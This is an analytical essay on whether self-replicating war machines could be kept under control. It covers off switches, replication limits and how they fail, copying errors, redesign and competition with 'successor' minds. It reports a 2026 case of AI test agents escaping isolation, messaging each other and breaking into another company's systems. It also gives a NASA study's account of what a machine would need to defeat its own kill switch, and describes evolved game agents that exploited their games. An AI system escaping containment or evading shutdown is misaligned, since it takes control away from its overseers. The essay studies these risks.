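A robot controlled by radio needs a rule for what to do when it loses the signal. As an example of outside control, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces the safety rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. Each robot must cut the power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its operator's signal. This works in an arena, but on a battlefield it would let the enemy disarm a whole force by jamming its radios for a second. An army would want its robots to keep operating without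 a signal, but then it couldn't recall them while the jamming lasted.

As a compromise, each machine could be built to stop unless it receives new permission at set intervals, such as every 30 days. Brief jamming would not stop the machines, and those whose owner had disappeared would shut down within a month. In that month a population that doubles yearly would grow by about 6%, but one that doubles daily would grow a billionfold, so the compromise suits only large machines that replicate slowly. The enemy would also know exactly how long it had to keep jamming to shut the machines down. A government that expected to lose its headquarters early in a war would want a much longer interval, or no time limit.

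The enemy might also capture the channel and send the stop order itself. Cryptography can largely prevent this. Each machine can hold a key that checks orders but can't produce them, so an enemy who takes a machine apart still can't forge orders. But the owner has to protect the secret key that produces them. If only a few copies exist, they may be destroyed along with the headquarters, while keeping more copies makes the key easier to steal. An owner who loses the key can no longer give the machines orders. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which the survivors of a war can't tell the automatic factories that it is over, and the factories go on using up the country's raw materials.

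In wartime, the enemy has the most to gain from using a machine's off switch, so each side is safer without switches on its own machines, even though both might prefer that everyone's machines had them. Neither side can easily check whether the other has removed its switches, because removing them may take only a change to a few lines of software.

### Built-in limits and how they fail

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that designers can make replicators "inherently safe", and can make the chance of a malfunction as low as they like by combining dozens of safeguards. The safeguards they rely on most deliberately leave a gap in closure by keeping the machine physically apart from something it needs to copy itself. Such a limit fails safe, because copying stops if the supply breaks down. A machine limited by a counter or clock has everything it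 needs to keep copying itself, so the counter or clock must work properly to make it stop.

In the broadcast architecture, only the central computer holds the plans, so the robots cannot build anything without its instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this to a cell, whose nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, with instructions for making proteins. In one experiment the book cites, a molecule designed to block a single message cut production of the corresponding protein by 98%.

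An enemy could use a jammer to cut the robots off from their commanders. The army could reduce the risk by letting the robots fight on their own but copy themselves only under instruction, so that jamming would stop replication without disabling the defence. However, a besieged force most needs to make its own replacements, and its commanders would want the build plans stored on board in case the signal failed, which would allow the robots to copy themselves without instruction.

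The owner could instead withhold a part. If every machine needs a special chip that only one plant makes, there can never be more machines than the plant has shipped chips. Machines could take chips from wrecks, but that would only replace losses. This is probably the strongest of the limits, because it works even if no message reaches the machines. However, chips have to get through to the front, and the enemy can halt all growth by bombing one plant. An army would therefore stockpile chips near the fighting, and a stockpile of 10,000 allows 10,000 more machines whatever the owner later decides. The limit also fails if anyone else can make the chip, or if the machines can use an ordinary one from a scrapped vehicle.

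A limit on the number of generations does not depend on controlling supplies. In Freitas and Gilbreath's version, the factory's instructions include a fixed set of generation commands. Each generation crosses one off, and the last cannot copy itself. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that each machine also needs a limit on how many copies it makes. With a limit of one generation, the first machine could still build a million offspring. One way to limit both is a counter that drops by one in both the parent and the copy each time a machine copies itself, with copying disabled at zero. If the first machine's counter starts at n, there can never be more than 2ⁿ machines, or 1,024 if n is 10.

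Animal cells keep a rough count of their divisions. Caps on the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter at each division, and human cells stop dividing after about 50. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, studied telomeres as a model for machines on the Moon. A limit of 50 divisions would be no use to an army, since 50 doublings turn one machine into about 10¹⁵. The larger problem is that the body needs some cells to bypass the limit. The cells that produce eggs and sperm rebuild their caps with an enzyme called telomerase, and cancer cells use the same enzyme to keep dividing. Ellery concludes that counting mechanisms are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway".

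An army would probably want an equivalent of telomerase, such as a code that resets the robots' replication counters if the war goes on longer than planned. Anyone who stole the code could remove the limit on copying, and a fault that triggered the reset could do the same. A copying error might also disable a robot's counter.

Expiry dates also work without any contact. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of the robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, whose makers designed them to die after 20 years. For a replicator, the expiry date has to be the same calendar date for a machine and all its descendants. If each machine instead lasted five years from when it was built, and the machines doubled yearly, one machine would have left about 30 descendants by the time it died. The date is hard to choose in war because an enemy who learned it could wait for the whole force to switch itself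 off. An owner who feared this would set the date very late or add a way to extend it.

The last of these limits is an artificial feedstock or fuel. The Foresight guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, suggest making replicators completely dependent on a single artificial fuel, or on ingredients that don't exist in any natural environment. An owner who withholds fuel also stops existing machines once they run out, whereas a special chip lasts as long as the machine does. Ellery and a colleague had earlier proposed kill switches of this kind, which deny machines centrally supplied resources, but he notes that they wouldn't suit a probe travelling to another star. A force surrounded by the enemy is in much the same position. It would have to store fuel in advance, and the owner couldn't stop it until the store ran out. The enemy could also capture fuel dumps or learn to make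 the fuel, and use it to run captured machines.

Even if a replicator had all five limits, their failures would not be independent in a war, because a single commander, afraid of losing, could order engineers to remove every limit in the same week. If the failures were independent, and each limit failed one time in a hundred, all five would fail together one time in ten billion. Freitas and Merkle's calculation is about malfunctions, and it may well be right for a careful owner in peacetime. Against states that build unsafe replicators anyway, they would rely on defences modelled on those against germs, which they expect to be at least as effective.

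### Whether a replicating factory can always be unplugged

NASA's study group thought that a large lunar factory would be fairly easy to stop. The factory would produce all its energy in one place, so a signal from Earth on a special channel could cut the main power line. The group was less confident about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes. It wrote that once there were many of them, keeping control might be almost physically impossible. Most ground robots an army would want in battle are in or near that weight range.

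Freitas and Gilbreath list remedies to build in from the start. Crowded machines might lose the ability to replicate, report to a central site for dismantling, or fight one another. These rules limit how many machines share a place, so they would do little to stop a population from spreading into new territory. In "Autofac", too, each factory is restricted to its own area, but the network of factories has no boundary.

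The group then asked whether any off switch can be permanent. Could a designer build in a way for outsiders to interrupt a replicator that the replicator itself could never get round? It found no answer, so it asked a narrower question. What is the least sophisticated machine that could discover and defeat a disabling device inside it? The group concluded that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

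- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding or rewiring its own parts

Suppose the device is a hidden relay that cuts the power. To escape, the machine must realize that something inside it could switch it off, find the relay, work out how to bypass it, and do the rewiring. According to the group, a machine that lacked any one of these abilities probably couldn't escape. The group did not know whether having all four would be enough, and called that question an urgent subject for research.

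This was a distant worry in 1980. It is less so now, because AI systems routinely write programs, and any machine that repairs itself in the field needs to inspect and rebuild its own parts. The group also doubted that designers could solve the problem by hiding the switch. Spreading it through the whole machine might not help. Leaving it out of the machine's stored description might not help either, because theorists had already shown that a machine could copy itself by inspecting its own body.

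A machine that could defeat the switch might still have no reason to. The group gave one possible reason when it suggested that replicators might need "primitive survival instincts" to work alone. A weapon with orders to hold a bridge has another, because it can't hold the bridge if it is switched off. The group also wanted its machines to resist corrupting signals and commands, whether they came from other machines or from outside. A weapon would need this resistance because the enemy will send false orders. But a machine that is good at rejecting false orders will sometimes reject a real one, and it needs none of the four abilities to do so. As a further safeguard, the group suggested teaching machines right and wrong, but gave no method for doing so. It expected machines to follow a moral code more faithfully than people do.

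People could also become too dependent on a machine to turn it off. The group asked whether Americans could "unplug" all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, and concluded that it would be difficult or impossible, and often unwise. A country that relied entirely on replicators to hold its borders would have similar trouble shutting them down, even if every one of them obeyed orders.

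### Recalling a million machines

Suppose that when a war ends, an army orders its million replicators in the field to shut down. The order works on 99.9% of them, which would be an excellent result for almost any equipment, but a thousand keep running. If those double every year, there will be about a million again in ten years, because ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024.

In general, if a fraction f of the machines doesn't obey and the doubling time is T, the population recovers in

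T × log₂(1/f).

A more reliable off switch therefore delays the robots' recovery only a little. If the shutdown order fails on one machine in a million, a single machine survives and restores the population in about 20 years, only ten years longer than if the order had failed on one in a thousand.

The outcome depends heavily on why the thousand did not obey. If they were in tunnels when the order went out, the army can send it again. A second order that also works on 99.9% would leave about one machine, and a third would probably leave none. If their receivers don't work, or if they reject the order as a forgery, repeating it won't help. If the fault is in the stored description, every machine they build will have it too, so none of the new million will obey the order.

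The calculation also assumes that machines never wear out, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes as unlikely in practice. If the thousand machines lasted three years on average, the recovery would take about 19 years instead of ten.

The owner could also hunt the survivors. If the population doubled each year and the owner then destroyed 90% of it, the thousand machines would be gone in about five years. If the owner destroyed only 60% each year, it would take more than 30 years. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest building predator machines, either to attack one kind of replicator or to take apart any foreign machine they meet. Like the defenders that Freitas later proposed against grey goo, the predators would not have to replicate if they worked fast enough, but they would need to be carefully controlled themselves. Even a thousand machines would be manageable only if somebody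 could find them, and weapons are usually built to be hard to find.

### Mines, malware and software agents

Landmines are a simple case of lost contact, because most have no receiver. Argentine forces laid thousands on the Falkland Islands in 1982, and clearance teams finished removing them only in November 2020. Mines from other old wars still kill and injure people every year. A weapon can therefore stay dangerous for decades after a war without intelligence or the ability to repair itself. But mines cannot replicate, so their number only falls once people stop laying them, which made it possible to clear the Falklands.

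Mines are also evidence that armies will sometimes accept an expiry date. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves, with no more than one in 1,000 still working after 120 days. This is the same 99.9% as in the recall example, but it is a good standard for mines because the remaining ones don't multiply. Armies had their own reasons to accept it, since they may want to cross the same ground later. A commander would be less willing to let machines expire while they were still holding off an enemy.

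Malware copies itself, and its writers have tried several of the limits described above. The program that spread across American networks in 1988, which Farmer and Belin mention, checked whether each computer already had a copy. Robert Morris, who wrote it, worried that administrators would fake the result to keep the program out, so he made it copy itself anyway about one time in seven. Copies accumulated and the computers slowed until they were unusable. An army would have reason to weaken its robots' limits in the same way, because it would also expect an opponent to exploit them.

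Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon against Iran's uranium centrifuges, had an expiry date in June 2012 and a limit of three infections from each USB stick. It still reached roughly 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with centrifuges. It did little damage to them because it attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, had no such limit on what it attacked. It targeted Ukraine in 2017 but crippled companies around the world, including some in Russia.

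The WannaCry worm, which spread in 2017, tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got a reply. A British researcher noticed that nobody owned the address, registered it, and halted most of the outbreak within hours. This helped hospitals, but a military designer would worry that an outsider could disable an entire robot force the same way. The switch also depended on contact, so computers that couldn't reach the address remained vulnerable.

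In the most recent case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigations published in August by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of agents had taken part and that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. About a week after the attack, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. An off switch would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not know it needed to use one. An army with machines scattered over a battlefield could easily be just as slow to notice that it had lost control of some of them.

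The incident is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop a physical replicator. The agents were software that ran on existing computers and built no hardware, and people could still disconnect those computers or cut off their electricity. Replicators in the field would collect their own power and make their own bodies, so an owner who lost contact with them would have to find them one by one.

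## What copying errors and redesign would do to later generations

If an army lost control of its replicators and they went on copying themselves for decades, then according to the argument's fifth premise, selection would make the later machines differ from the ones the army built. The variants it acts on could come from random copying errors, which engineers can make extremely rare, or from deliberate redesign, which is much harder to prevent and which an army at war would probably encourage.

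### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection:

- *Variation*: the members of a population differ from one another.
- *Differences in success*: some of those differences affect how many offspring a member leaves.
- *Heredity*: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the features that matter.

These conditions apply to machines as well as animals, because they don't require genes. A replicator built to von Neumann's scheme has heredity, because each machine passes on a copy of its stored description. Differences in reproductive success would be hard to avoid, since a machine that needed less copper than its neighbours, or was harder for the enemy to spot, would tend to leave more copies.

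Of the conditions for evolution, variation is the one a manufacturer can hope to remove. If every copy is exact, all the machines have the same design and selection cannot change anything. Animals always vary, because no living thing copies its genes perfectly. Machines would evolve only if someone deliberately allowed it or failed to prevent it. Von Neumann wanted to allow evolution, whereas people who design replicators for manufacturing usually want to prevent it, as Taylor and Dorin note.

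An army could introduce a little variation by fielding several models of robot. If one model doubled in number every 11 months and another every 12, the ratio of the faster to the slower would grow by a factor of about three and a half over 20 years. But this selection acts only on existing models and ends when the fastest-replicating one has crowded out the rest, so further change requires new variants.

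### Errors in the blueprint

A parent robot can check a new copy of its digital blueprint before using it. It computes a short number, called a checksum, from the copy and compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the robot discards the copy and makes another. With a 256-bit cryptographic checksum, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching.

Machines can also repair damage to their programs. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) proposes keeping several copies of the program and adding error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let a machine recover damaged ones. One of its examples, the Golay code, can store every 12 bits as 23 and correct up to three errors in those 23.

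Suppose a blueprint is ten billion bits long, a little over a gigabyte, and that copying gets one bit in a million wrong. Without an error-correcting code, each copy would contain about 10,000 errors. The Golay code fails to correct a block of 23 bits only if at least four of them are wrong, which has a chance of about 9 × 10⁻²¹. The blueprint has some 830 million blocks, so the chance of any uncorrected error in a whole copy is about seven in a trillion. The code nearly doubles the memory the blueprint needs, but a machine the size of a tank could easily carry the extra memory.

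The few errors that got through would rarely improve anything. Farmer and Belin wrote that random variation in the computer viruses of their day was "almost always destructive", and Ellery likewise expects mutations to make a replicator fail. A random change to the program that moves a robot's arm is far more likely to jam the arm than to speed it up.

A copying error is unlikely to produce a better gripper, but many different errors could disable a restraint, such as a counter that limits copying. A machine with a broken counter may otherwise work perfectly well. Designers could reduce this risk by making the restraint essential, so that a machine whose counter fails can't copy itself.

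The checking equipment can fail too. Some bacteria lose part of their ability to repair DNA and then mutate many times faster than normal. These strains sometimes take over when conditions change, because they acquire useful mutations sooner. A replicator that stopped checking its copies might have a similar advantage, and it would also save the time spent checking. To guard against this, machines could check one another's blueprints as well as their own.

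In the early 1990s Ralph Merkle also argued that replicators should never exchange parts of their designs, as living things do through sex, and that international rules should forbid it. Exchange would let a line of replicators with one rare, useful change get another from its neighbours, instead of both having to arise in the same line of descent. Many bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics this way. An army would find Merkle's rule inconvenient. If the enemy was jamming its radios, it might want its machines to pass software updates directly to one another, which the rule would forbid.

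### The error threshold

Without error correction, the design would stay intact only if selection removed altered machines faster than copying errors produced them. The German chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that selection can do this only up to a certain error rate. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an online essay, applies his result to self-replicating machines and argues that even a machine that can make all its own parts (100% closure) will eventually fail if errors build up over the generations.

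The *error threshold* is the rate of copying errors above which a population loses its working design. Suppose a design is L symbols long and the chance of miscopying each symbol is u. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is then

(1 − u)ᴸ ≈ e^(−uL).

Suppose also that a machine with the original design makes s copies for every one that an altered machine makes. The original design can hold its own only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means that

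u < ln(s) / L.

For a blueprint of ten billion bits and an original that copies itself twice as fast as the altered machines (s = 2), the limit is 0.69 / 10¹⁰ errors per bit, or about 7 errors in 10¹¹ bits. At that rate half of all copies are perfect, which cancels the original's twofold advantage. A tenfold advantage would raise the limit only from an average of 0.7 errors per blueprint to 2.3.

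Above the threshold, the original design dwindles even though it is still the best one, because copying errors produce altered versions faster than it can outbreed them. Those versions give rise to others, and the population becomes a changing mix of designs, none of which lasts. The machines may still persist for a long time if the altered ones can copy themselves, but selection can no longer preserve any improvement.

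With a brittle design, most altered machines would not work, and the main effect of errors would be waste. If each machine builds one working copy a year, the population doubles yearly. If half the copies don't work, doubling takes about 20 months. The population shrinks only if there are too few working copies to replace the machines lost.

Staying below the threshold protects only the parts of the design that help a machine copy itself. The code for recognising a surrender or obeying a recall does not help with copying, so selection will not preserve it. Suppose this code takes up a million bits, and one error occurs per 10¹¹ bits copied, a rate seven times below the threshold. Each copying then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of damaging the code. After 20 doublings there are about a million machines, each an average of ten copyings removed from the first, so about 100 of them carry damaged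 code. If the damage makes them ignore orders, a recall will select strongly for disobedience by shutting down the rest and leaving those 100 to repopulate the area.

This example assumes no error correction. Even with the poor memory in the earlier example, the Golay code would put the machines about a hundred billion times below the threshold. Eigen's result is therefore a serious problem for a careless designer, or for a machine too small to carry the extra bits, but not for replicators in general.

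### Errors that a checksum cannot find

Machines built from a perfect blueprint can still have defects. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that inaccurate manufacturing could stop a line of replicators "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. Kowald, who studies ageing, calls this an error catastrophe. He takes the idea from Leslie Orgel's 1963 work on how cells make proteins, though the term is also used in discussions of Eigen's threshold.

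Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which are themselves made partly of protein, so a faulty ribosome can help build an even worse one. Later mathematical models have two possible outcomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins.

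A replicator's lathes and welders could deteriorate in the same way. Kowald illustrates this with a model of space probes that he himself calls a toy. A probe of generation n works at a fraction S(n) = qⁿ of the original's quality, and the time it needs to build a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d),

where S_d is the quality at which copying stops and k sets the overall speed. He assumes that each generation loses 5% (q = 0.95), that copying fails when quality falls to 10%, and that a copy takes 500 years at first. The line breaks down after 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home, and they slow down long before that. The first 100 light years take them 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000.

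The model makes breakdown certain whenever q is below 1, so it can't show whether a real machine would break down. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that avoids breakdown, but argues that they would have no reason to, because accuracy takes time and nobody who launches a probe will live to see its fiftieth generation. The quickest design rejects fewer parts and lets quality decline.

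This argument about motives may suit an army better than an alien civilisation. In a five-year war, machines that copied themselves once a year would need only five good generations. In Kowald's model, a fifth-generation machine takes about a third longer to build a copy than the original, and a general might well accept that delay. The machines would also become harmless sooner if they escaped, though this could still take several decades.

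Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes can make replication as accurate as the designer wants. But he treats Kowald's errors as mutations, and codes can't correct physical faults such as a bent lathe. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* separates the two kinds of error and recommends measurement, feedback control and testing for the physical kind. This is a better answer, because a machine can measure its parts against something that doesn't wear out, such as the wavelength of laser light. Accuracy can also improve from one generation of tools to the next. Nineteenth-century engineers made very flat metal plates from rough ones by scraping three of them against each other in turn.

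Kowald's model also gives every probe the same loss of quality. In a real population, some machines would have better tools than others. Those machines would build more copies, and the copies would have better tools too. This selection might slow or stop the decline in quality, depending on how much the machines varied.

### The dispute over space probes

Kowald contributed to an argument about extraterrestrial life that began around 1980. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that any advanced civilisation would send out self-copying probes. These could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. Since we see no probes, Tipler concluded that no such civilisations exist.

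Some critics of self-replicating space probes thought they would be too dangerous to build. Science Frontiers summarised letters to *Physics Today* in 1982 that warned that radiation could alter the probes' programs and, with them, their objectives. Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known version of this case in 1983. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* reports their view that self-reproducing probes are too much like viruses for anyone to build, because they would endanger their makers and every species they met. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) explain in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* that a mutated probe might lose its original goals and multiply like a cancer, perhaps destroying the life it was supposed to find.

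Tipler answered that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can design safeguards against bad mutations. Keith Wiley added in 2011 that probes would copy themselves few times compared with the cells in a human body. Nicholson and Forgan find that comparison unfair, since one probe would contain many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. They still agree that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. Their simulation doesn't test this, because it assumes that every copy is perfect.

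Ellery, who sides with Tipler, relies partly on the small number of generations. If each probe builds two others, 24 generations produce about 424 billion probes, enough for the whole Galaxy. He thinks this is too few generations for the probes to evolve into predators and prey. That seems right for a change that requires many small steps. But a cancer-like probe might need only one error, which could occur in any of the 424 billion copies. In the Golay example, about three of those copies would contain an uncorrected error. A checksum would almost certainly catch them, so Ellery's conclusion can still hold, but it depends much more on the quality of the checks than on the number of generations.

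Wiley also argued that mutated probes would have trouble preying on healthy ones, because all would be flying outwards at the same top speed. Battlefield robots would not have that protection, because they would be competing for the same ground and wrecks.

Tipler and Ellery show that a careful builder could keep errors under control, while Sagan and Newman doubt that a prudent one would take the risk, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Ellery replies that every civilisation would have to be that prudent, since a single one could fill the Galaxy. But a single careless builder could fill it too. A government losing a war is less likely to be careful than a civilisation planning a million-year voyage, and it will not have time to test 24 generations before it deploys the first.

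### Redesign on purpose

Most of this dispute concerns accidents, but Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to change mainly by design. Their illustration is a giraffe that decides its offspring would benefit from longer necks and edits their genes. At first people would do the editing, as they already revise the blueprints of cars. Farmer and Belin call this stage "symbiotic" because both people and machines gain from it. Later, as the machines became more intelligent, they would edit their own blueprints. As evidence of how fast such change can be, Farmer and Belin cite human culture, which took people from early language to the Moon in perhaps 50,000 years.

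A designer can change several parts at once. A stronger motor may be useless or harmful without thicker wires, tougher gears and a larger battery. Random errors would have to produce all four changes together, unless each change was useful by itself.

A new design can also spread much faster if machines can share it. Suppose an improved machine doubles every nine months in a population of a million that doubles every 12. If the improvement passes only from parent to offspring, and losses hit both kinds equally, the new kind needs about 60 years to catch up in numbers. This would be true of a lucky mutation as well, so random evolution in large, slow machines could hardly affect the war they were built for. If the improved machine instead sends its blueprint to the others and they all start building it, half the population will be of the new kind within about a year. (For microscopic machines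 that double every 75 seconds instead of every 100, the 60 years shrink to about 100 minutes.)

Error correction does not prevent changes introduced by redesign, because it only makes each copy match the original. A redesign supplies a new original, with a new checksum, and the machines then copy it as faithfully as they copied the old one. Good error correction may even aid redesign, since it protects the improvements from random damage.

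A better barrier would be to extend the cryptographic check on orders to blueprints, so that the machines would build only what the owner had approved. They could then redesign their offspring only by bypassing the check or obtaining the secret key. But if the enemy cut a force off, the check would also keep it from adapting to a new kind of jamming until it could contact headquarters again, which would give its commanders a strong reason to let the machines have a key of their own.

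Ellery's probes raise the same difficulty. He lists much the same abilities as NASA's study group did for a machine that escapes its programming, but he thinks designers can restrict them fairly easily. For example, they could store the controller in read-only memory so that it can't learn. Yet he also says that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, which implies an ability to learn or evolve, and he expects its makers to upgrade it by broadcasting new designs. It is hard to see how one machine could have all of these features. Some parts could be fixed and others open to change, but then its safety would depend on how well the designers chose which parts to fix.

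War would speed up redesign. The enemy keeps changing its weapons, so an unchanged design becomes less effective, as Ukraine's drone workshops have found. New models replace old ones sooner when losses are heavy, and each side can copy features from machines it captures. Testing takes time, so commanders in a hurry would probably accept designs that nobody had tested for more than a generation or two.

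The machines' bodies would still change more slowly than their software, because a new type of motor may need new tools, and those tools may need parts that the population can't produce (the closure problem again). Replicators could change their rules for choosing targets or deciding which orders to obey without any new tools. If they did redesign themselves, their behaviour would probably change first, and an observer might not be able to tell from their appearance that it had changed.

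### What evolution experiments have found

Researchers have watched self-copying programs evolve since the early 1990s, when the biologist Tom Ray created a computer world called Tierra. Schmidgall and Hays (2021) recount in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* that a single ancestor in Tierra could give rise to tens of thousands of different programs. In a later system, Avida, programs evolved the ability to solve logic puzzles that earned them computing time. These results show that self-copying machines of a sort can evolve, but Ray had to add random mutations deliberately and invent a simple programming language whose programs could survive them, because ordinary programs break too easily.

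Physical experiments have been much more limited. In 2015 researchers at the University of Cambridge and ETH Zurich described a robot arm that glued together small robots from plastic cubes, some with motors inside. A camera measured how far each one moved, and a computer altered and recombined the designs of the best to produce the next ten. After ten generations the fastest robots moved about twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation. The small robots could not build anything themselves. The arm built them and the researchers decided what counted as success, so the process was closer to breeding than to natural selection.

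Schmidgall and Hays, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, came closer to natural selection by giving their simulated organisms no goal except staying alive. Each organism was a small neural network that controlled a simulated robot or a player in a video game. The organisms lived in a row of cells, and at every step each had some chance of putting a slightly altered copy of itself into an empty neighboring cell. Organisms that lived longer therefore left more copies. In the simplest test, an organism died when it let a pole fall off a moving cart. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 had lived, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled every cell.

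In the games, survival often led to behaviour that the games' designers had not intended:

- In *Space Invaders*, where the game ended when the last alien died, the organisms shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire.
- In *Pong*, they found a position from which the ball went back and forth forever, so neither side scored.
- In one version of a boxing game, the early successes won quickly, but more cautious fighters that ran down the clock later replaced them.

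A simulated robot arm that had to touch targets to get energy learned to whirl in a circle, hitting every position where a target could be. It went back to reaching carefully when the researchers made movement use up energy.

The boxing and *Space Invaders* results are the most interesting ones for weapons. Once nobody rewards a machine for winning, one that attacks an armed enemy risks being destroyed, while one that hides can go on copying itself. Selection might therefore make the machines less aggressive over time, at least towards opponents who could hurt them, whereas Farmer and Belin feared that the descendants of war machines might be even more hostile than people. Less aggressive machines would not necessarily be safer, since they would still need metal and might fight anyone who kept them from it, and machines that are good at hiding are harder to clear away.

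The simulations are only weak evidence for this. Schmidgall and Hays built copying into the program, so an organism didn't have to find materials or spend time making offspring. The organisms' bodies also never changed. Small random changes to a neural network usually alter its behaviour slightly, whereas a random change to an engineer's blueprint is likely to break the machine.

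## Why simple replicators might outcompete designed minds

The argument's sixth premise is that simple war machines would displace the minds people had designed as successors. How bad this would be depends on what those minds were supposed to carry on, and people who have looked forward to such successors disagree about that.

### What a successor is meant to carry on

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to take over human culture, including science and engineering, and pass it on to their own descendants without any help from human bodies. People might join them by having their brain activity copied into a machine, because Moravec thought a person is a pattern, not the tissue that supports it, and survives if the pattern does. The book also has a chapter on "wildlife", meaning computer viruses and other programs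 that live at the expense of the systems around them.

In 1994, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in Scientific American "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" and answered yes, but "they will be our children". He wanted people to replace their bodies and brains with better ones, and he cared most about the ability to think. Countless creatures had died in the course of evolving it, and he thought it was our job to see that this had not been for nothing.

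Neither of them gave much weight to whether the machines would feel anything. Samuel Butler even counted a lack of feeling as an advantage. According to Taylor and Dorin, he thought machines without emotions would become everything that "the best and wisest man can ever dare to aim at". In the recent debate over a "worthy successor", the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who popularised the phrase, takes nearly the opposite view. He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. In particular, he wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. According to WIRED, he held a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 where AI researchers and philosophers discussed what such a mind would need.

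Others require that human values such as kindness or a love of beauty survive. This is the most demanding standard, because a machine could know all of human science and be conscious, and still care about nothing that people care about.

Many people think that replacing humanity would not be a success, however good the replacement. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar view in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would go better without us. He thought someone could still side with humanity without proving that humans are better than the aliens, because being human is reason enough. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, suggested in 2025 that ideas about AI succession spread partly because they comfort people who are building a technology they fear. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the ideas are false.

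Farmer and Belin answer that no species has lasted forever and that there is no reason to think humans are an exception. This reply is weak because it shows at most that humanity will change or end at some point, which gives nobody a reason to bring the end forward. Successors that take over after humans are gone are also very different from successors that push humans out.

The sixth premise adds little for anyone who agrees with Williams, because humanity has already lost by the time one kind of machine displaces another. It matters to people who would regard good successors as a consolation, or as the goal itself. They would disagree about how much is lost. For example, a war machine that kept a copy of the world's libraries would preserve some of what Moravec wanted but nothing that Faggella wants.

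### The race in numbers

According to the competition argument, machines multiply more slowly if they have a trait that uses up materials, energy or time without helping them survive or copy themselves. These machines become a smaller and smaller share of the population, even if the trait is a good one.

Suppose successor minds spend part of their output on music, or on looking after people, and therefore double every 13 months, while replicators double every 12. In 13 years the replicators double 13 times and the successors 12 times, so the ratio of replicators to successors doubles every 13 years. If the successors start with a lead of 1,000 to 1, it takes ten of these doublings, or about 130 years, for the replicators to draw level. With doubling times of T_r for the replicators and T_s for the successors, a lead of L to 1 lasts

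log₂(L) × T_r × T_s / (T_s − T_r).

If the two kinds are equally good at building, but the successors spend a fraction c of their output on things that don't help them grow, the formula simplifies and the ratio doubles every T_r / c. In the example, c is one thirteenth, or about 8%.

To overtake the successors in this example, the replicators need to reproduce faster, but they also need enough room. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that exponential reproduction can't continue, because everything that reproduces takes up space. If the successors began with 1,000 tonnes of machines and the replicators with one tonne, the successors would outweigh the Earth after 68 years, and they would still outweigh the replicators by about 27 to 1.

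Selection continues after the world is full, but it may act much more slowly. If a war destroyed machines as fast as both sides could build them, the replicators would still catch up in 130 years. If both sides instead only replaced machines that wore out after 20 years on average, and each got materials in proportion to its numbers and building speed, the replicators would need roughly 1,700 years.

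The two doubling times also have to stay the same throughout that time. Both sides would presumably be redesigning themselves, and one good invention could easily be worth more than a month. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi similarly argues that technology has recently changed too quickly for institutional practices that suit one level of technology to take over before the next arrives. He adds that this protection might disappear if technology eventually stopped advancing.

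Lastly, simple replicators can outcompete designed minds only if both need the same things. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. Bacteria multiply far faster than people but have not replaced us, largely because they mostly live on different things. Successor minds and war machines would probably both need metal and power, so they would compete much more directly than people and bacteria do. But replicators that could not leave the Earth would pose little threat to a successor that lived on the Moon.

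The winners of this competition could live worse than the losers. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support many more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this if asked. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

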